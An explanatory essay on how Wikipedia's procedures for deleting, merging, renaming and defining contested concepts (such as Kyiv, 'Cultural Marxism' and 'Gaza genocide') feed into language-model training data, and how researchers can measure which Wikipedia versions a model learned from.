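# How Wikipedia's editorial decisions shape the way language models name, define and rank contested concepts

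## How Wikipedia settles disputes over concepts, and how its text reaches a model

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing, which includes Wikipedia. Johnson and Lescak (2022), in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*, write that many large language models, perhaps all, have used Wikipedia extensively. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, got more than half of its training data from Wikipedia.

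When Wikipedia's editors decide whether a disputed idea deserves an article, what to call it or how to define it, they also decide a small part of what later models train on. It is harder to determine whether that part noticeably changes a model's answers, and doing so takes some knowledge of what editors can decide and how each decision changes the text. Wikipedia's language editions share core content rules but can differ on details such as which sources count as reliable. The procedures below are those of the English edition.

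### Who decides

Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief. Under its consensus policy, editors settle content by agreement, and the quality of an argument counts for more than the number of people who make it. Editors make most changes without discussion, and a change is presumed to have consensus until someone disputes or reverts it. Editors then discuss the dispute on the article's talk page. If they get stuck, they can bring in outsiders, for instance through a "request for comment", a neutrally worded notice that invites others to join. Administrators, who are editors with extra powers such as deleting pages and blocking accounts, police behaviour rather than content, as does the Arbitration Committee, the panel that handles the most intractable conflicts.

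An argument needs some basis in policy, so editors usually disregard "I just don't like it." Three policies govern content. Verifiability means that readers can check a statement against a reliable source. The ban on original research excludes theories that no reliable source has published. Neutral point of view requires editors to represent all the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion, and editors cannot suspend this policy even by consensus.

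The words "in proportion" matter most for contested concepts. Wikipedia calls this principle due weight, which means that a viewpoint gets space according to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of its popularity among editors or the public. The article on the Earth leaves out modern belief in a flat Earth, which the article on the flat Earth covers at length. People dispute how neutral the results are, but the procedure gives editors a reason to put one view first and another in a late paragraph, or to leave it out.

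When editors fail to agree, as often happens, the outcome depends on what they were discussing. An article proposed for deletion normally stays. Disputed wording usually goes back to what it was before the proposal, although contentious material about living people is often removed. A title reverts to the most recent stable one. If there has never been a stable title, the article takes the one its first major contributor used once it was no longer a stub (a very short article). A title that has stood for ten years may therefore reflect either an agreement or just that contributor's choice. A consensus decision is an outcome that editors reach by discussion under the site's policies and record on a talk page or on a deletion, merge or move page. The only way to tell whether a given piece of wording came from such a decision is to check that record.

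### Deletions, merges and redirects

Deletion is the most drastic outcome. Wikipedia usually deletes a page about a concept because reliable sources have not covered the concept enough to meet its notability guidelines, or because the concept is a new coinage or private theory with no reliable source behind it. Under Wikipedia's deletion policy, a deletion discussion runs for at least seven full days, and an administrator deletes the page only if there is consensus to do so, which is not decided by counting votes. Pages that obviously do not belong can be deleted more quickly, but a single objection blocks this process, so a contested concept tends to end up in a full discussion.

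Deleting an article removes its current version and all earlier versions from public view. Developers build training data from snapshots, which are dated copies of all Wikipedia's text. Snapshots taken after the deletion lack the article, but older ones still contain it. Other articles may well still mention the concept in passing.

A merge moves one article's content into another. Wikipedia's information page on merging lists several reasons to merge, including overlap between two pages, a text too short to stand alone, and a subject not notable enough for its own page. For example, "flammable" and "non-flammable" can share an article on flammability. Any editor may carry out an uncontroversial merge without asking. If the subject is controversial, editors first discuss the proposal, normally for a week or more, on the talk page of the article that would receive the text. An uninvolved editor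 judges the result if it is unclear. A deletion discussion can also end in a merge as a compromise.

After a merge, an article becomes at most a section of another article. The editor who performs the merge copies over "some or all" of the content, and so largely decides how much survives. The concept also tends to lose its own opening definition, because it now appears under another title, after the definition of something broader. The merge can happen long after the decision. Thousands of articles are waiting to be merged, mainly because the people who supported merging them never did the copying, and until somebody does, each snapshot contains the old article intact.

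After moving the text, the editor replaces the old page with a redirect, a page that sends readers to another title. In an example from Wikipedia's redirect guideline, the whole body of the page "UK" is one line of code containing the word REDIRECT and the title "United Kingdom". When a corpus builder's script strips out the code, at most the target's title remains, and a page with no prose is easy to discard. A redirect therefore keeps the old name searchable but gives a model almost nothing to learn from. Web crawls are a partial exception, because a crawler that requests the old title receives the full target article, with a short note at the top giving the old title.

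### Titles and primary topics

Wikipedia editors call changing an article's title a move. The main principle in Wikipedia's article titles policy is to prefer the name that a significant majority of independent, reliable, English-language sources use, so the article is titled "Aspirin" rather than "Acetylsalicylic acid", and "Spanish flu" rather than "1918 influenza pandemic". If a subject changes its name, editors give extra weight to sources written after the change.

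Wikipedia generally uses a subject's common name as the article title even when that name is loaded, as "Boston Massacre" is. But editors often avoid trendy slogans that may not last and colloquialisms that have an obvious and far more encyclopedic alternative. "Climategate", the popular name for the 2009 leak of emails from a British climate research centre, became "Climatic Research Unit email controversy". Editors could cite the common-name rule to keep the first title or the exceptions to drop it. The policy limits the grounds for argument, but editors still have to settle the title through discussion.

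Wikipedia's page *Requested moves/Controversial* classes a move, or renaming of an article, as potentially controversial if anyone has debated the title before or could reasonably disagree with the change. Editors then file a request. According to Wikipedia's requested moves page, a reviewer moves the article after about seven days if there is consensus. Otherwise the reviewer closes the request as "not moved" or "no consensus", or extends the discussion. Under *Requested moves/Closing instructions*, anyone who has already taken a clear position may not close the request.

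After a move, the new title appears at once, and the software leaves a redirect at the old one. The article's first sentence usually changes too, because editors try to use the title as its subject. Other articles change more slowly, because links to the old name still work through the redirect and editors have little reason to hurry to rewrite the sentences around them. A snapshot taken soon after a move can therefore contain the new name in the article and the old one in many other places.

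Some disputes are over which of a term's meanings is the primary topic, the one readers reach first when they search for the term alone. Wikipedia's disambiguation guideline, in *Disambiguation/PrimaryTopicDefinition*, gives two tests. By usage, a topic is primary if readers who search for the term are more likely to want it than all the other topics combined, and much more likely to want it than any single one. By long-term significance, it is primary if it has substantially greater enduring notability and educational value than any other topic. The tests can give different answers (a new film may attract more readers than an old idea for a year or two), and Wikipedia has no single criterion for choosing between them. "Energy" leads to the article on the physical quantity, but "Mercury" has no primary topic among the element, the planet and the god, so it leads to a disambiguation page,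 which lists links to the articles on each meaning.

Under Wikipedia's broad-concept article guideline, when a term's meanings are related, editors should write one article on the broadest understanding of the term rather than merely list its variants. For a contested concept this is a major decision, because editors must then write a general definition that covers the competing versions.

Choosing a primary topic changes little prose by itself. An article on the planet Mercury uses the word "Mercury" throughout, whether or not its title ends in "(planet)". The choice mostly affects titles, links and the notes at the top of a page that direct readers to other articles. A merge or a rewritten definition changes much more of the text that a model trains on.

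### The opening sentence

The lead is the part of an article before the first heading. Under Wikipedia's *Manual of Style/Lead section*, editors should begin it with a concise definition in plain English, if the subject can be defined, and make the article's title the subject of that sentence where possible. Significant alternative names go in bold nearby, as in "Mumbai, also known as Bombay, is the capital of the Indian state of Maharashtra." The rest of the lead summarises the article, including any prominent controversies, giving each point due weight.

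Changing a lead requires no special procedure. On most pages any editor can rewrite it, and if others object, they discuss it on the talk page as they would any other wording. These disputes can be over a word or two, such as whether to call a practice "a therapy" or "a pseudoscientific therapy". The edit is small, but it changes the one sentence written to say what the practice is.

### From the site to a training corpus

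Corpus builders choose which Wikipedia pages to take and how to turn them into clean text. Johnson and Lescak found that almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models include every article in the main namespace, whatever its quality or subject. That namespace holds the articles but not the talk pages or deletion debates. A model trained on such a dataset is therefore trained on the outcome of a dispute without the argument that produced it, unless a general web crawl also supplies the discussion page.

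Disambiguation pages are in Wikipedia's main namespace, alongside articles, but are not articles themselves, as the Wikipedia essay *Disambiguations are cheap* explains. A dataset built from the whole namespace therefore includes them. Guo and colleagues filtered them out of a multilingual dataset in 2020, along with list articles, because such pages were unlikely to contain good prose. Johnson and Lescak describe this filtering as an exception to the usual practice.

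Cleaning methods vary more. One widely available script removes only some basic markup. The tool behind BERT's data also expanded templates, the reusable blocks that editors insert into many pages. Guo and colleagues set out to remove tables, lists and reference sections. The notes that point readers to other meanings of a title are templates, so they may remain in one corpus and be missing from another. Johnson and Lescak were writing in 2022, and developers may filter differently today, so the documentation of a model's own corpus is a better guide. Wikipedia's text also reaches models through general web crawls, so a corpus can contain several copies of one article, including old versions. Developers can also give some sources more weight than others.

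### Training, perplexity and retrieval

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Repeating this over an enormous corpus stores a great deal of information in the weights, as Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Datasets for Large Language Models*. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no consistent way of answering questions. Post-training uses example conversations and people's ratings of answers to turn the base model into an assistant. It can also change which words the model tends to use, so an assistant and its base model may use different names for the same thing.

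Because a model assigns probabilities, researchers can measure how likely it is to produce a piece of text. Suppose the prompt is "The pandemic that began in 1918 is known as the" and each word is one token. The figures below are invented.

| Continuation | Probability of each word in turn | Probability of the whole name | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish flu | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.48 | −0.73 | 1.44 |
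| 1918 influenza pandemic | 0.05, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.018 | −4.02 | 3.82 |

The probability of the whole name is the product of the separate probabilities. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers take natural logarithms and add them, which gives the log-probability; the closer it is to zero, the more likely the text. Perplexity averages over length. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−log-probability / N)

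The second name has a perplexity of exp(4.02 / 3), or about 3.82. On average, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 3.82 equally likely words. A perplexity of 1 would mean complete certainty.

This imaginary model is about 27 times as likely to produce "Spanish flu" as the longer name, but the two names' perplexities are much closer because "pandemic" is easy to predict after "1918 influenza". Low perplexity on an article's opening sentence may mean that the model trained on that article many times, or only that the sentence is plain and conventional.

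Wikipedia's text can also reach a model through retrieval, which doesn't change the model's weights. Some assistants search for documents while they answer and place the text they find in the prompt, next to the user's question. An edit made to Wikipedia in the morning can therefore appear in an answer that afternoon, but that answer wouldn't be evidence of what the model learned in pretraining.

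### The conceptual default

A model's conceptual default is how it names and defines a concept, and how it orders the concept's senses or the claims about it, when the prompt asks for no particular view. For example, if a user describes the emails from the climate research centre and asks what the affair was, the model may call it "Climategate" or "the Climatic Research Unit email controversy". It may define the affair as a hacking incident or as a dispute over scientists' conduct, and it may begin with the accusations or with the inquiries that followed.

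A model's default is what it tends to say across many neutral prompts. A single answer does not establish a default, because assistants usually generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently the next time. Most models can also supply a rival name or a critic's definition on request, but this shows only that the material is somewhere in the weights.

Moving an article to a new title should mainly affect the name a model uses by default, and rewriting the lead should mainly affect the definition. Merges, choices of primary topic and judgements of due weight bear most directly on the ranking, though a merge may also replace a narrow definition with a broad one. Deleting an article could affect all three, or none if newspapers and books keep using the term. A move may also have little effect, because editors choose titles based on what reliable sources call a thing,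 and a model may have trained on those sources too.

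## Choosing a decision to trace and predicting its effect

A match between a model's wording and Wikipedia's is weak evidence that Wikipedia shaped the model, because the model may have learned the wording from the same sources that Wikipedia's editors followed. In a fairer test, the researcher picks one editorial decision before querying the model, then writes down the answer to expect if that decision carried over into the model's answers and the answer to expect if it didn't. If the two predictions are the same, the researcher needs a different decision.

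### What makes a decision traceable

A traceable decision needs a clear date, because the test compares models trained on snapshots from before and after the decision. Wikipedia's public logs record moves and deletions to the minute. But editors may rewrite a lead a few words at a time over a year, in which case the researcher has to read through the page history and choose a version. The outcome also has to last, since a title that is in place for only a week may never appear in a snapshot.

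Other sources should still use the rival wording. Once newspapers, textbooks and websites have all switched, a model will use the new wording whatever Wikipedia's editors did. The concept also needs plenty of text from both before and after the decision, because a model may learn so little from a three-sentence article that nobody could detect the effect of changing it.

A researcher who tests only famous disputes gets an odd sample. Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues (2014), in *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia*, used a score that makes a wider search possible. It counts mutual reverts, in which two editors have each undone the other's work on an article:

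M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

E is the number of people who have edited the article. For each pair of editors who have reverted each other, Nᵈ and Nʳ are the numbers of edits the two have made to the article. The formula adds up the smaller number from each pair, leaving out the highest-scoring pair so that one personal feud does not dominate, and multiplies the sum by E. If an article has 500 editors and three such pairs, whose smaller numbers are 200, 40 and 10, leaving out the 200 gives a sum of 50 and a score of 25,000. In data from March 2010, the English edition's ten highest-scoring articles included those on global warming, circumcision, and race and intelligence.

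A high score shows that editors had a dispute, but a decision can be traced only if the dispute ended. The score also doesn't cover talk pages, where editors argue about titles, so it can miss a long dispute over a name.

### From Kiev to Kyiv

English speakers long wrote the name of Ukraine's capital as "Kiev", which comes from Russian, rather than "Kyiv", which comes from Ukrainian. Wikipedia's editors renamed its article "Kyiv" on 16 September 2020, on the thirteenth attempt and in the article's nineteenth year, according to a comment in *#KyivnotKiev* (2020), a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. By then they had filled fifteen archive pages with discussion of the title.

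Supporters of the move pointed to recent English-language sources, and the editor who closed the discussion found a "rough consensus" on that basis. The main argument for "Kiev" had always been that English readers saw it more often. It was still the more common spelling two months later, when a message on a mailing list of IANA (2020), the organisation that hosts the internet's time zone database, reported 135 million occurrences of "Kiev" and 48 million of "Kyiv". But such totals favour an old name because they include everything people wrote before the change, and Wikipedia's titles policy gives extra weight to what they wrote afterwards.

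Those counts make the move a good test. Suppose two models were trained on nearly the same corpus, except that one had a Wikipedia snapshot from August 2020 and the other had one from 2021. A model that matched overall usage on the web would write "Kiev" about three times in four. If the move affected the models' wording, the second model should write "Kyiv" clearly more often than the first when a neutral prompt asks about the present-day city. Otherwise, both should mostly write "Kiev". The definition should stay the same in either case, and if it changes too, the corpora probably differ in something besides the title. The prompts must also be about the city, because the dish chicken Kiev has its own name.

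Encyclopædia Britannica switched to "Kyiv" before Wikipedia did, renaming its article on 25 November 2019, according to *Name of Kyiv*, a Wikipedia article on the spelling. News outlets were changing too. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, "Kyiv" became so common in English that a model trained on later text would probably use it even if Wikipedia had kept "Kiev". The best models to test are therefore those whose training data ends in the roughly seventeen months between Wikipedia's move and the invasion. If such a model writes "Kyiv", there are several possible explanations, but if it trained on the new title and still writes "Kiev", that is good evidence that the move had little effect.

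### "Cultural Marxism"

Some academics use "cultural Marxism" to mean Marxist criticism of culture, especially the work of the Frankfurt School, a group of twentieth-century German social theorists. Since the 1990s, writers on the American right have used the term for an alleged effort by such intellectuals to undermine Western society. Scholars who have studied that allegation consider it a conspiracy theory with no basis in fact.

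Wikipedia's long-standing article on cultural Marxism was deleted on 30 December 2014, according to Russell Blackford's *Cultural Marxism and our current culture wars* in The Conversation. The debate was contentious, and Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, reopened it after it had closed. Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost (2015), reported that by July 2015 the title redirected to a section called "conspiracy theory" in the article on the Frankfurt School. This was formally a deletion and a redirect, but its effect resembled that of a merge, because the concept lost its own article and became a section of a broader one. In September 2020 editors gave the conspiracy theory a separate article, and the title "Cultural Marxism" came to redirect there. Another article, "Marxist cultural analysis", covers the academic approach.

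Editors who opposed a general article thought it treated Cultural Marxism as a real movement when it existed mainly in its enemies' accounts. Blackford, a Wikipedia administrator who tried to stop the deletion, replied that mainstream intellectual historians sometimes use the term too. Other editors cited peer-reviewed papers from the 1980s and 1990s. A writer in The American Conservative, whose work was a main source for Wikipedia's entry on the theory, objected that he had never alleged a conspiracy. An editor complained in Wikipedia's *Talk:Cultural Marxism conspiracy theory/Archive 27* that the redirect implied that anyone who used the phrase was an antisemite, because the target article describes the theory as antisemitic.

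That complaint implies that if the redirect carried over to a model, the model should give much the same answer to "What is cultural Marxism?" as to "What is the Cultural Marxism conspiracy theory?" Its answer to the first question should open with the conspiracy theory and put the academic sense second, or leave it out. Otherwise, the two answers should differ, and the answer about the bare phrase might begin with the Frankfurt School's ideas and then turn to the allegation.

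A search engine has produced something like the first result. In The American Spectator's *Cultural Marxism and Its Conspirators*, a critic describes searching Google for "cultural Marxism" and getting a boxed definition of the conspiracy theory, taken from Wikipedia's Frankfurt School article. The episode shows how a section of a broad article can become the definition of a phrase, but it isn't evidence about what a model learns in training, because Google had looked the text up.

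This case is hard to test because almost every large language model was built after the deletion. A researcher who wants a "before" model would have to train one on an old snapshot that still contains the article. It is easier to compare models from before and after September 2020, but the conspiracy theory already came first by then, so the new article should lead to a fuller definition rather than a new ranking. Academic work on the conspiracy theory also grew during those years and could have moved a model's answers in the same direction.

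### "Gaza genocide"

In January 2024, three months into the war in Gaza, Wikipedia's article was called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza", and "Gaza genocide" was only a redirect. On *Talk:Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza/Archive 1*, one editor proposed merging the article with its counterpart on the Hamas-led attack of October 2023, but editors kept the two separate.

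A move request followed on 3 May. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024) reports that 32 editors backed "Gaza genocide", 26 backed "Gaza genocide accusation" and 23 backed "Gaza genocide question", with some supporting more than one. Joe Roe, an uninvolved editor, closed the request in July and found a rough consensus for "Gaza genocide". He gave less weight to comments that simply denied there was a genocide, because they did not appeal to policy.

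Supporters argued that reliable sources used the phrase and that scholars largely agreed with it. They cited articles in the *Journal of Genocide Research* and a poll of Middle East scholars in which a third called Israel's actions genocide and 41% called them "major war crimes akin to genocide". They added that a title need not be a claim, giving Wikipedia's article "Extraterrestrial life" as an example. Opponents answered that an unqualified title would break the neutrality policy because many sources disputed the charge. They said "accusation" or "question" better described an article about a debate. In Roe's summary, supporters thought the title only mentioned the phrase, while opponents thought it used the phrase to describe Israel's actions.

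After the move, the article's first sentence still said that Israel "has been accused" of genocide. Editors had changed the name without adopting the charge as a definition, so a researcher can test the effects of the name and the definition separately. If only the name change affected a model, it should call the subject "the Gaza genocide" but attribute the charge to those who make it. If the name change had no effect, the model should refer to "allegations" or "accusations" of genocide.

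Editors later rewrote the lead, and by early November 2025 it described the genocide as a fact in Wikipedia's own voice. Wales objected on the talk page that the claim was "highly contested". He suggested opening with which governments and organisations had described Israel's actions as genocide and which had rejected that description. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) reports editors' replies. One said that Wikipedia does not treat all voices as equal, and that if it did, its article on the Earth would present the planet's shape as open to debate. Another accused Wales of asking editors to "betray scholarship" under political pressure. In November 2026 the first sentence still defined the subject as the intentional destruction of the Palestinian people in Gaza by Israel, and a later paragraph of the lead gave Israel's denial.

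If the new lead influenced a model, the model should define the Gaza genocide as a genocide without attributing the claim. If it didn't, the model should keep the attribution, even if it uses the new name. Other causes could produce either answer. A United Nations commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars both concluded in 2025 that Israel was committing genocide, so Wikipedia's sources changed along with its lead. A developer may also train an assistant to attribute disputed political claims, which would hide any effect of the lead.

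The article on the Hamas-led attack is a partial control, because its title still included "Allegations of genocide" when editors dropped "allegations" from the title of the Gaza article. Some editors called that a double standard. Another thought it might be justified if academic sources called one event a genocide and not the other. If a model had become blunter about such charges in general, it should drop "allegations" for both events. If it dropped the word only for Gaza, the title change could explain that, but so could a difference in the sources.

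The wording also spread to other articles. Jewish Journal reported that an editor closed a request for comment in September 2024 in favour of including the Gaza genocide in another article in Wikipedia's own voice. That November, editors added it to the list of genocides. Heller, in *Wikipedia's Israel page now unequivocally states Jewish state is 'committing genocide'*, found the claim in the lead of the article on Israel. This repetition gives a model more text to learn from, but makes it harder to tell which decision affected the model.

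### From the type of decision to the prediction

When editors merge an article on a narrower concept into one on a broader concept, the ranking should change because the narrower concept now comes after the broader one, often in fewer words. A model trained on that text should tend to introduce the narrower concept as a part or variety of the broader one.

A redirect adds almost no text, but editors stop writing about the two names separately and often give the old name as an alternative in the target article's lead. A model should then treat the names as synonyms. If the target article never mentions the old name, the model has nothing in Wikipedia to connect the two, and the old name may keep whatever meaning other sources give it.

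The first sentence of a Wikipedia article usually has the form "X is a Y", which is also the form of a good answer to "What is X?" Rewording that sentence should therefore change the Y in a language model's answer.

| Decision | What it should affect | If it carried over | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from "Kiev" to "Kyiv", September 2020 | Name | "Kyiv" becomes more frequent; same definition | "Kiev" stays dominant |
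| Deletion of "Cultural Marxism", then a redirect to a section, 2014–15 | Ranking | Conspiracy theory first, academic sense second or absent | Academic sense first, or both side by side |
| Redirect from "Cultural Marxism" to the conspiracy theory's own article, after September 2020 | Whether two names mean one thing | Same answer for both names | Broader answer for the bare phrase |
| Move to "Gaza genocide", July 2024 | Name | "The Gaza genocide", with the charge attributed | "Allegations" or "accusations" of genocide |
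| New lead for "Gaza genocide", by November 2025 | Definition | A genocide, without attribution | A charge that named parties make |
| Any merge into a broader article | Ranking | Broader concept first | Narrower concept defined on its own terms |

### Direct evidence on merges and redirects

No study appears to have directly measured how merging or redirecting a Wikipedia article affects a language model's answers. The predictions for both rest on how the text changes and on the assumption that a model orders ideas as its training data does. The assumption is plausible for a concept that people discuss mainly on Wikipedia, but less so for one that hundreds of newspaper articles treat as a separate concept.

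A researcher could use Wikipedia's backlog of unfinished merges to test whether merging a concept's article into a broader one makes a model more likely to treat the concept as part of the broader one. The researcher would take a model trained on a single snapshot of Wikipedia and compare concepts in the backlog, which still have their own articles, with similar concepts whose articles editors merged promptly. If merging has this effect, the model should treat the promptly merged concepts as part of broader ones more often. However, editors may merge the easiest cases first, and a model might treat those concepts this way even without a merge. To check for that, the researcher would put the same questions to a model trained on a snapshot older than any of the merges.

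## Finding out how often a model saw an article, and in which version

Comparing models trained before and after an editorial decision works only if the later model trained mostly on the new text. The researcher therefore needs to know how many times that model trained on the article, and how many of those copies had the new wording. The date of the Wikipedia snapshot in the training corpus isn't enough to determine this, because other web pages in the corpus may contain many older copies of the article.

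### Share, weight and passes

Developers seldom train on each source in proportion to its size. They give each source a mixture weight, which is its share of training, and a small source with a high weight comes round more than once. One complete run through a source is a pass:

passes = mixture weight × total training tokens / tokens in the source

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, shows how much a source's weight can affect how often a model sees it. Wikipedia supplied 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens OpenAI collected, or 0.6%, but made up 3% of the training mix. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so it saw the Wikipedia text about three times (the paper gives 3.4, because the 3% is rounded). It saw less than half of the largest source, a filtered web crawl. The Pile, an open corpus from the same year, also gave Wikipedia extra weight by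 repeating a March 2020 snapshot three times, as Cheng, Marone and colleagues note in *Dated Data* (2024).

Corpora have since grown much faster than Wikipedia. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of about three trillion tokens. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.14%, while pages from web crawls make up 81%. The Wikipedia text comes from March 2023 snapshots of the English and Simple English editions. Simple English has its own articles on many of the same subjects, so a model may train on two encyclopedia definitions of one concept. The builders dropped every page of 25 words or fewer, a rule that would remove redirects.

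A larger share of Wikipedia in the training data doesn't always mean more passes over its articles. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes small research models trained from a mixture of 60 billion tokens, 6.0% of them from Wikipedia, which is about 40 times Dolma's share. But the largest model trained on only 50 billion tokens and the smallest on 12 billion. If the researchers drew evenly from the mixture, the largest model saw about five in six of the Wikipedia articles and the smallest saw one in five. A test of the smallest model for the effect of a single article would therefore probably involve an article the model never saw.

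Developers now also choose when in training Wikipedia appears. *Apertus* (2025), which documents an open Swiss model, lists 33 billion tokens of cleaned Wikipedia in the last stage of pretraining. That is about 2.2% of the stage, which runs from 13.5 to 15 trillion tokens. English Wikipedia has only about four billion tokens, so the figure must include other languages, repeats or both. In this stage the developers switch to their best sources and lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. The learning rate controls how much each batch of text can change the model's weights.

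*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data source by source. The model, Soofi S, was trained on about 27 trillion tokens. Academic and wiki text together made up 8.0% of the mixture in the main phase and 6.4% in the next phase, when the learning rate fell. Wikipedia's own share must be lower than either figure. The developers also repeated a synthetic collection five times, and that collection includes Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic text. A rewrite can keep an article's definition but change its wording, so it is hard to tell which version of the article it came from.

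Some developers include no Wikipedia snapshot. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on 400 billion tokens from four sources, mostly web pages. It made 0.89 passes over each source, so no document was repeated. However, two of the sources, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, are separate web collections. Their builders removed duplicates within each collection, but the OPEN-1B developers did not check for duplicates between the two. If both contained a copy of the same Wikipedia article, the copies would count as two documents. Finding out how many times this model saw an article therefore requires searching the corpus for it.

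For many models, nobody outside the company can do that search. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data, including its size. Developers of models with downloadable weights can disclose almost as little. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (November 2026) found no published token total for Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash or MiniCPM5-2B. To estimate what these models had trained on, the researchers had to assume a mixture of 80% web text and 20% Wikipedia within each language. The 20% is a guess, far above any of the documented weights for Wikipedia. If the real figure were 2%, an estimate of Wikipedia exposure based on 20% would be ten times too high.

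### Copies that deduplication misses

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its articles, and many websites do. Corpus builders try to remove the resulting duplicates, but Cheng and colleagues found that many remain.

A web corpus can contain several copies of a Wikipedia article even after filtering. RefinedWeb, a corpus behind the Falcon models, excludes every page from wikipedia.org so that developers can add a clean snapshot later. It still contains copies from other sites, including two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their reference numbers, because an editor had added a citation earlier in the text and raised each later number by one. C4 was made from a single web crawl of April 2019, and its builders kept only one copy of any repeated run of three sentences, but it still contains two copies of the article on Natalie Portman that differ only in their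 spacing. The web-crawl part of RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model, contains the opening of the article on Adam Sandler ten times, although its builders had removed duplicate paragraphs.

Many of these copies are old. Cheng and colleagues found that a web crawl from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. This is probably because some sites copy an article once and never update it, so the crawler collects the same outdated text every year.

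Even deduplication that works as intended can preserve old wording. Soldaini and colleagues removed web pages with repeated addresses from Dolma, then identical documents, then identical paragraphs. Suppose editors rewrote an article's first paragraph five times and left the rest alone, and copies of all six versions ended up on different sites. The last step would reduce the unchanged paragraphs to one copy each but keep all six versions of the first paragraph, since no two are identical. If that paragraph defined a contested concept, the corpus would contain every disputed version of the definition.

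### Finding the version that a model fits best

Cheng and colleagues devised a way to date the Wikipedia text in a model's training data without access to that data. They took the 5,000 most edited articles, leaving out topics that had no article in 2016, and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. If a model trained mostly on the versions from one month, it should predict those versions best, so its perplexity should be lowest on them.

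For each month, they measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every article, which usually include the title's first use and the definition. They discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results, partly because a page sometimes turns into a redirect for a month, and averaged the rest. They then put each model's averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

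The month that scores 0 is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The scale lets readers compare different models' curves, but it stretches a nearly flat curve to the same height as a steep one. Cheng and colleagues advise treating the cutoff as a spread of dates, because the low point is not always sharp.

They checked the method in two ways. On New York Times articles, the perplexity of models trained on the Pile rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web data ends. They also searched nearly four trillion tokens of open training data for copies of the Wikipedia articles. For each article, they took the ten closest matches to its opening, kept any that differed from a monthly version by less than 20%, and assigned each to the month it most resembled.

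The curves for Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, three model families trained only on the Pile, had a clear low point in March 2020, the month of the Pile's Wikipedia snapshot. Pythia also comes in a version trained on a deduplicated Pile, without the deliberate repeats of Wikipedia. That version's curve lost the sharp low point, and the model fitted earlier text better. The two versions of Pythia differ mainly in the removal of duplicates, so this is good evidence that the three passes over Wikipedia had made the models fit the snapshot better than the older web copies.

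RedPajama contains a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, but the model trained on it best fitted the Wikipedia of mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. The true proportion may be higher, because Cheng and colleagues searched with wording from the 2023 snapshot, which should make recent copies easier to find. FalconRW, a model trained only on RefinedWeb, fitted Wikipedia from around January 2020, even though RefinedWeb contains no pages from wikipedia.org and its crawls run to February 2023.

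Model size made little difference. Smaller Pythia and LLaMA models had more jagged curves, but their low points fell on the same dates. Cheng and colleagues also tested three models whose training data they could not inspect. Llama 2 and Mistral fitted much older Wikipedia text, while Google's Gemma fitted text from roughly 2021.

### Newer models

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the measurement on five later models with the original code. The table lists some of the earlier results first, then theirs.

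| Model | End of training data | Best-fitting Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW 7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 |
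| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | May 2019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 |

The mismatch did not go away as developers moved to newer data. OLMo 2 fits older Wikipedia text than the first OLMo does, although OLMo 2's training data ends later. The two sizes of Llama 3.2 fit Wikipedia text from dates 18 months apart, possibly because their curves are shallow and have no clear low point. All five replications used models whose data ends in 2023, so they are a weak guide to the models of late 2026, especially those whose developers save Wikipedia for the last stage of training.

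Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested a different way to date a model. They gave it prompts such as "In 2015 there" and checked whether it continued with a past-tense verb such as "was" or with "is" or "will". Across 13 base models, the year at which the past tense stopped being more likely fell, on average, within about ten months of the end of the training data. The dates from the Wikipedia method missed the end of the training data by 2.7 years on average. They treat this gap as an error, which is fair for finding when a model's data ends. But the gap is useful for tracing an edit to Wikipedia, because a model can train on news from 2023 and still fit the Wikipedia of 2019.

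This affects the choice of models for the "Kyiv" test. Llama 3.1 trained on data up to December 2023, more than three years after editors renamed the article, but it best fits Wikipedia text from 16 months before the renaming. Most of the copies it trained on may therefore have had the old title, so if it writes "Kiev", that would be poor evidence that titles have no influence.

### Why the method cannot settle a single decision

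Cheng and colleagues repeated their measurement with progressively fewer articles. The effective cutoffs matched those from the full set when they used 100 or more articles, but the trends became less consistent with 50.

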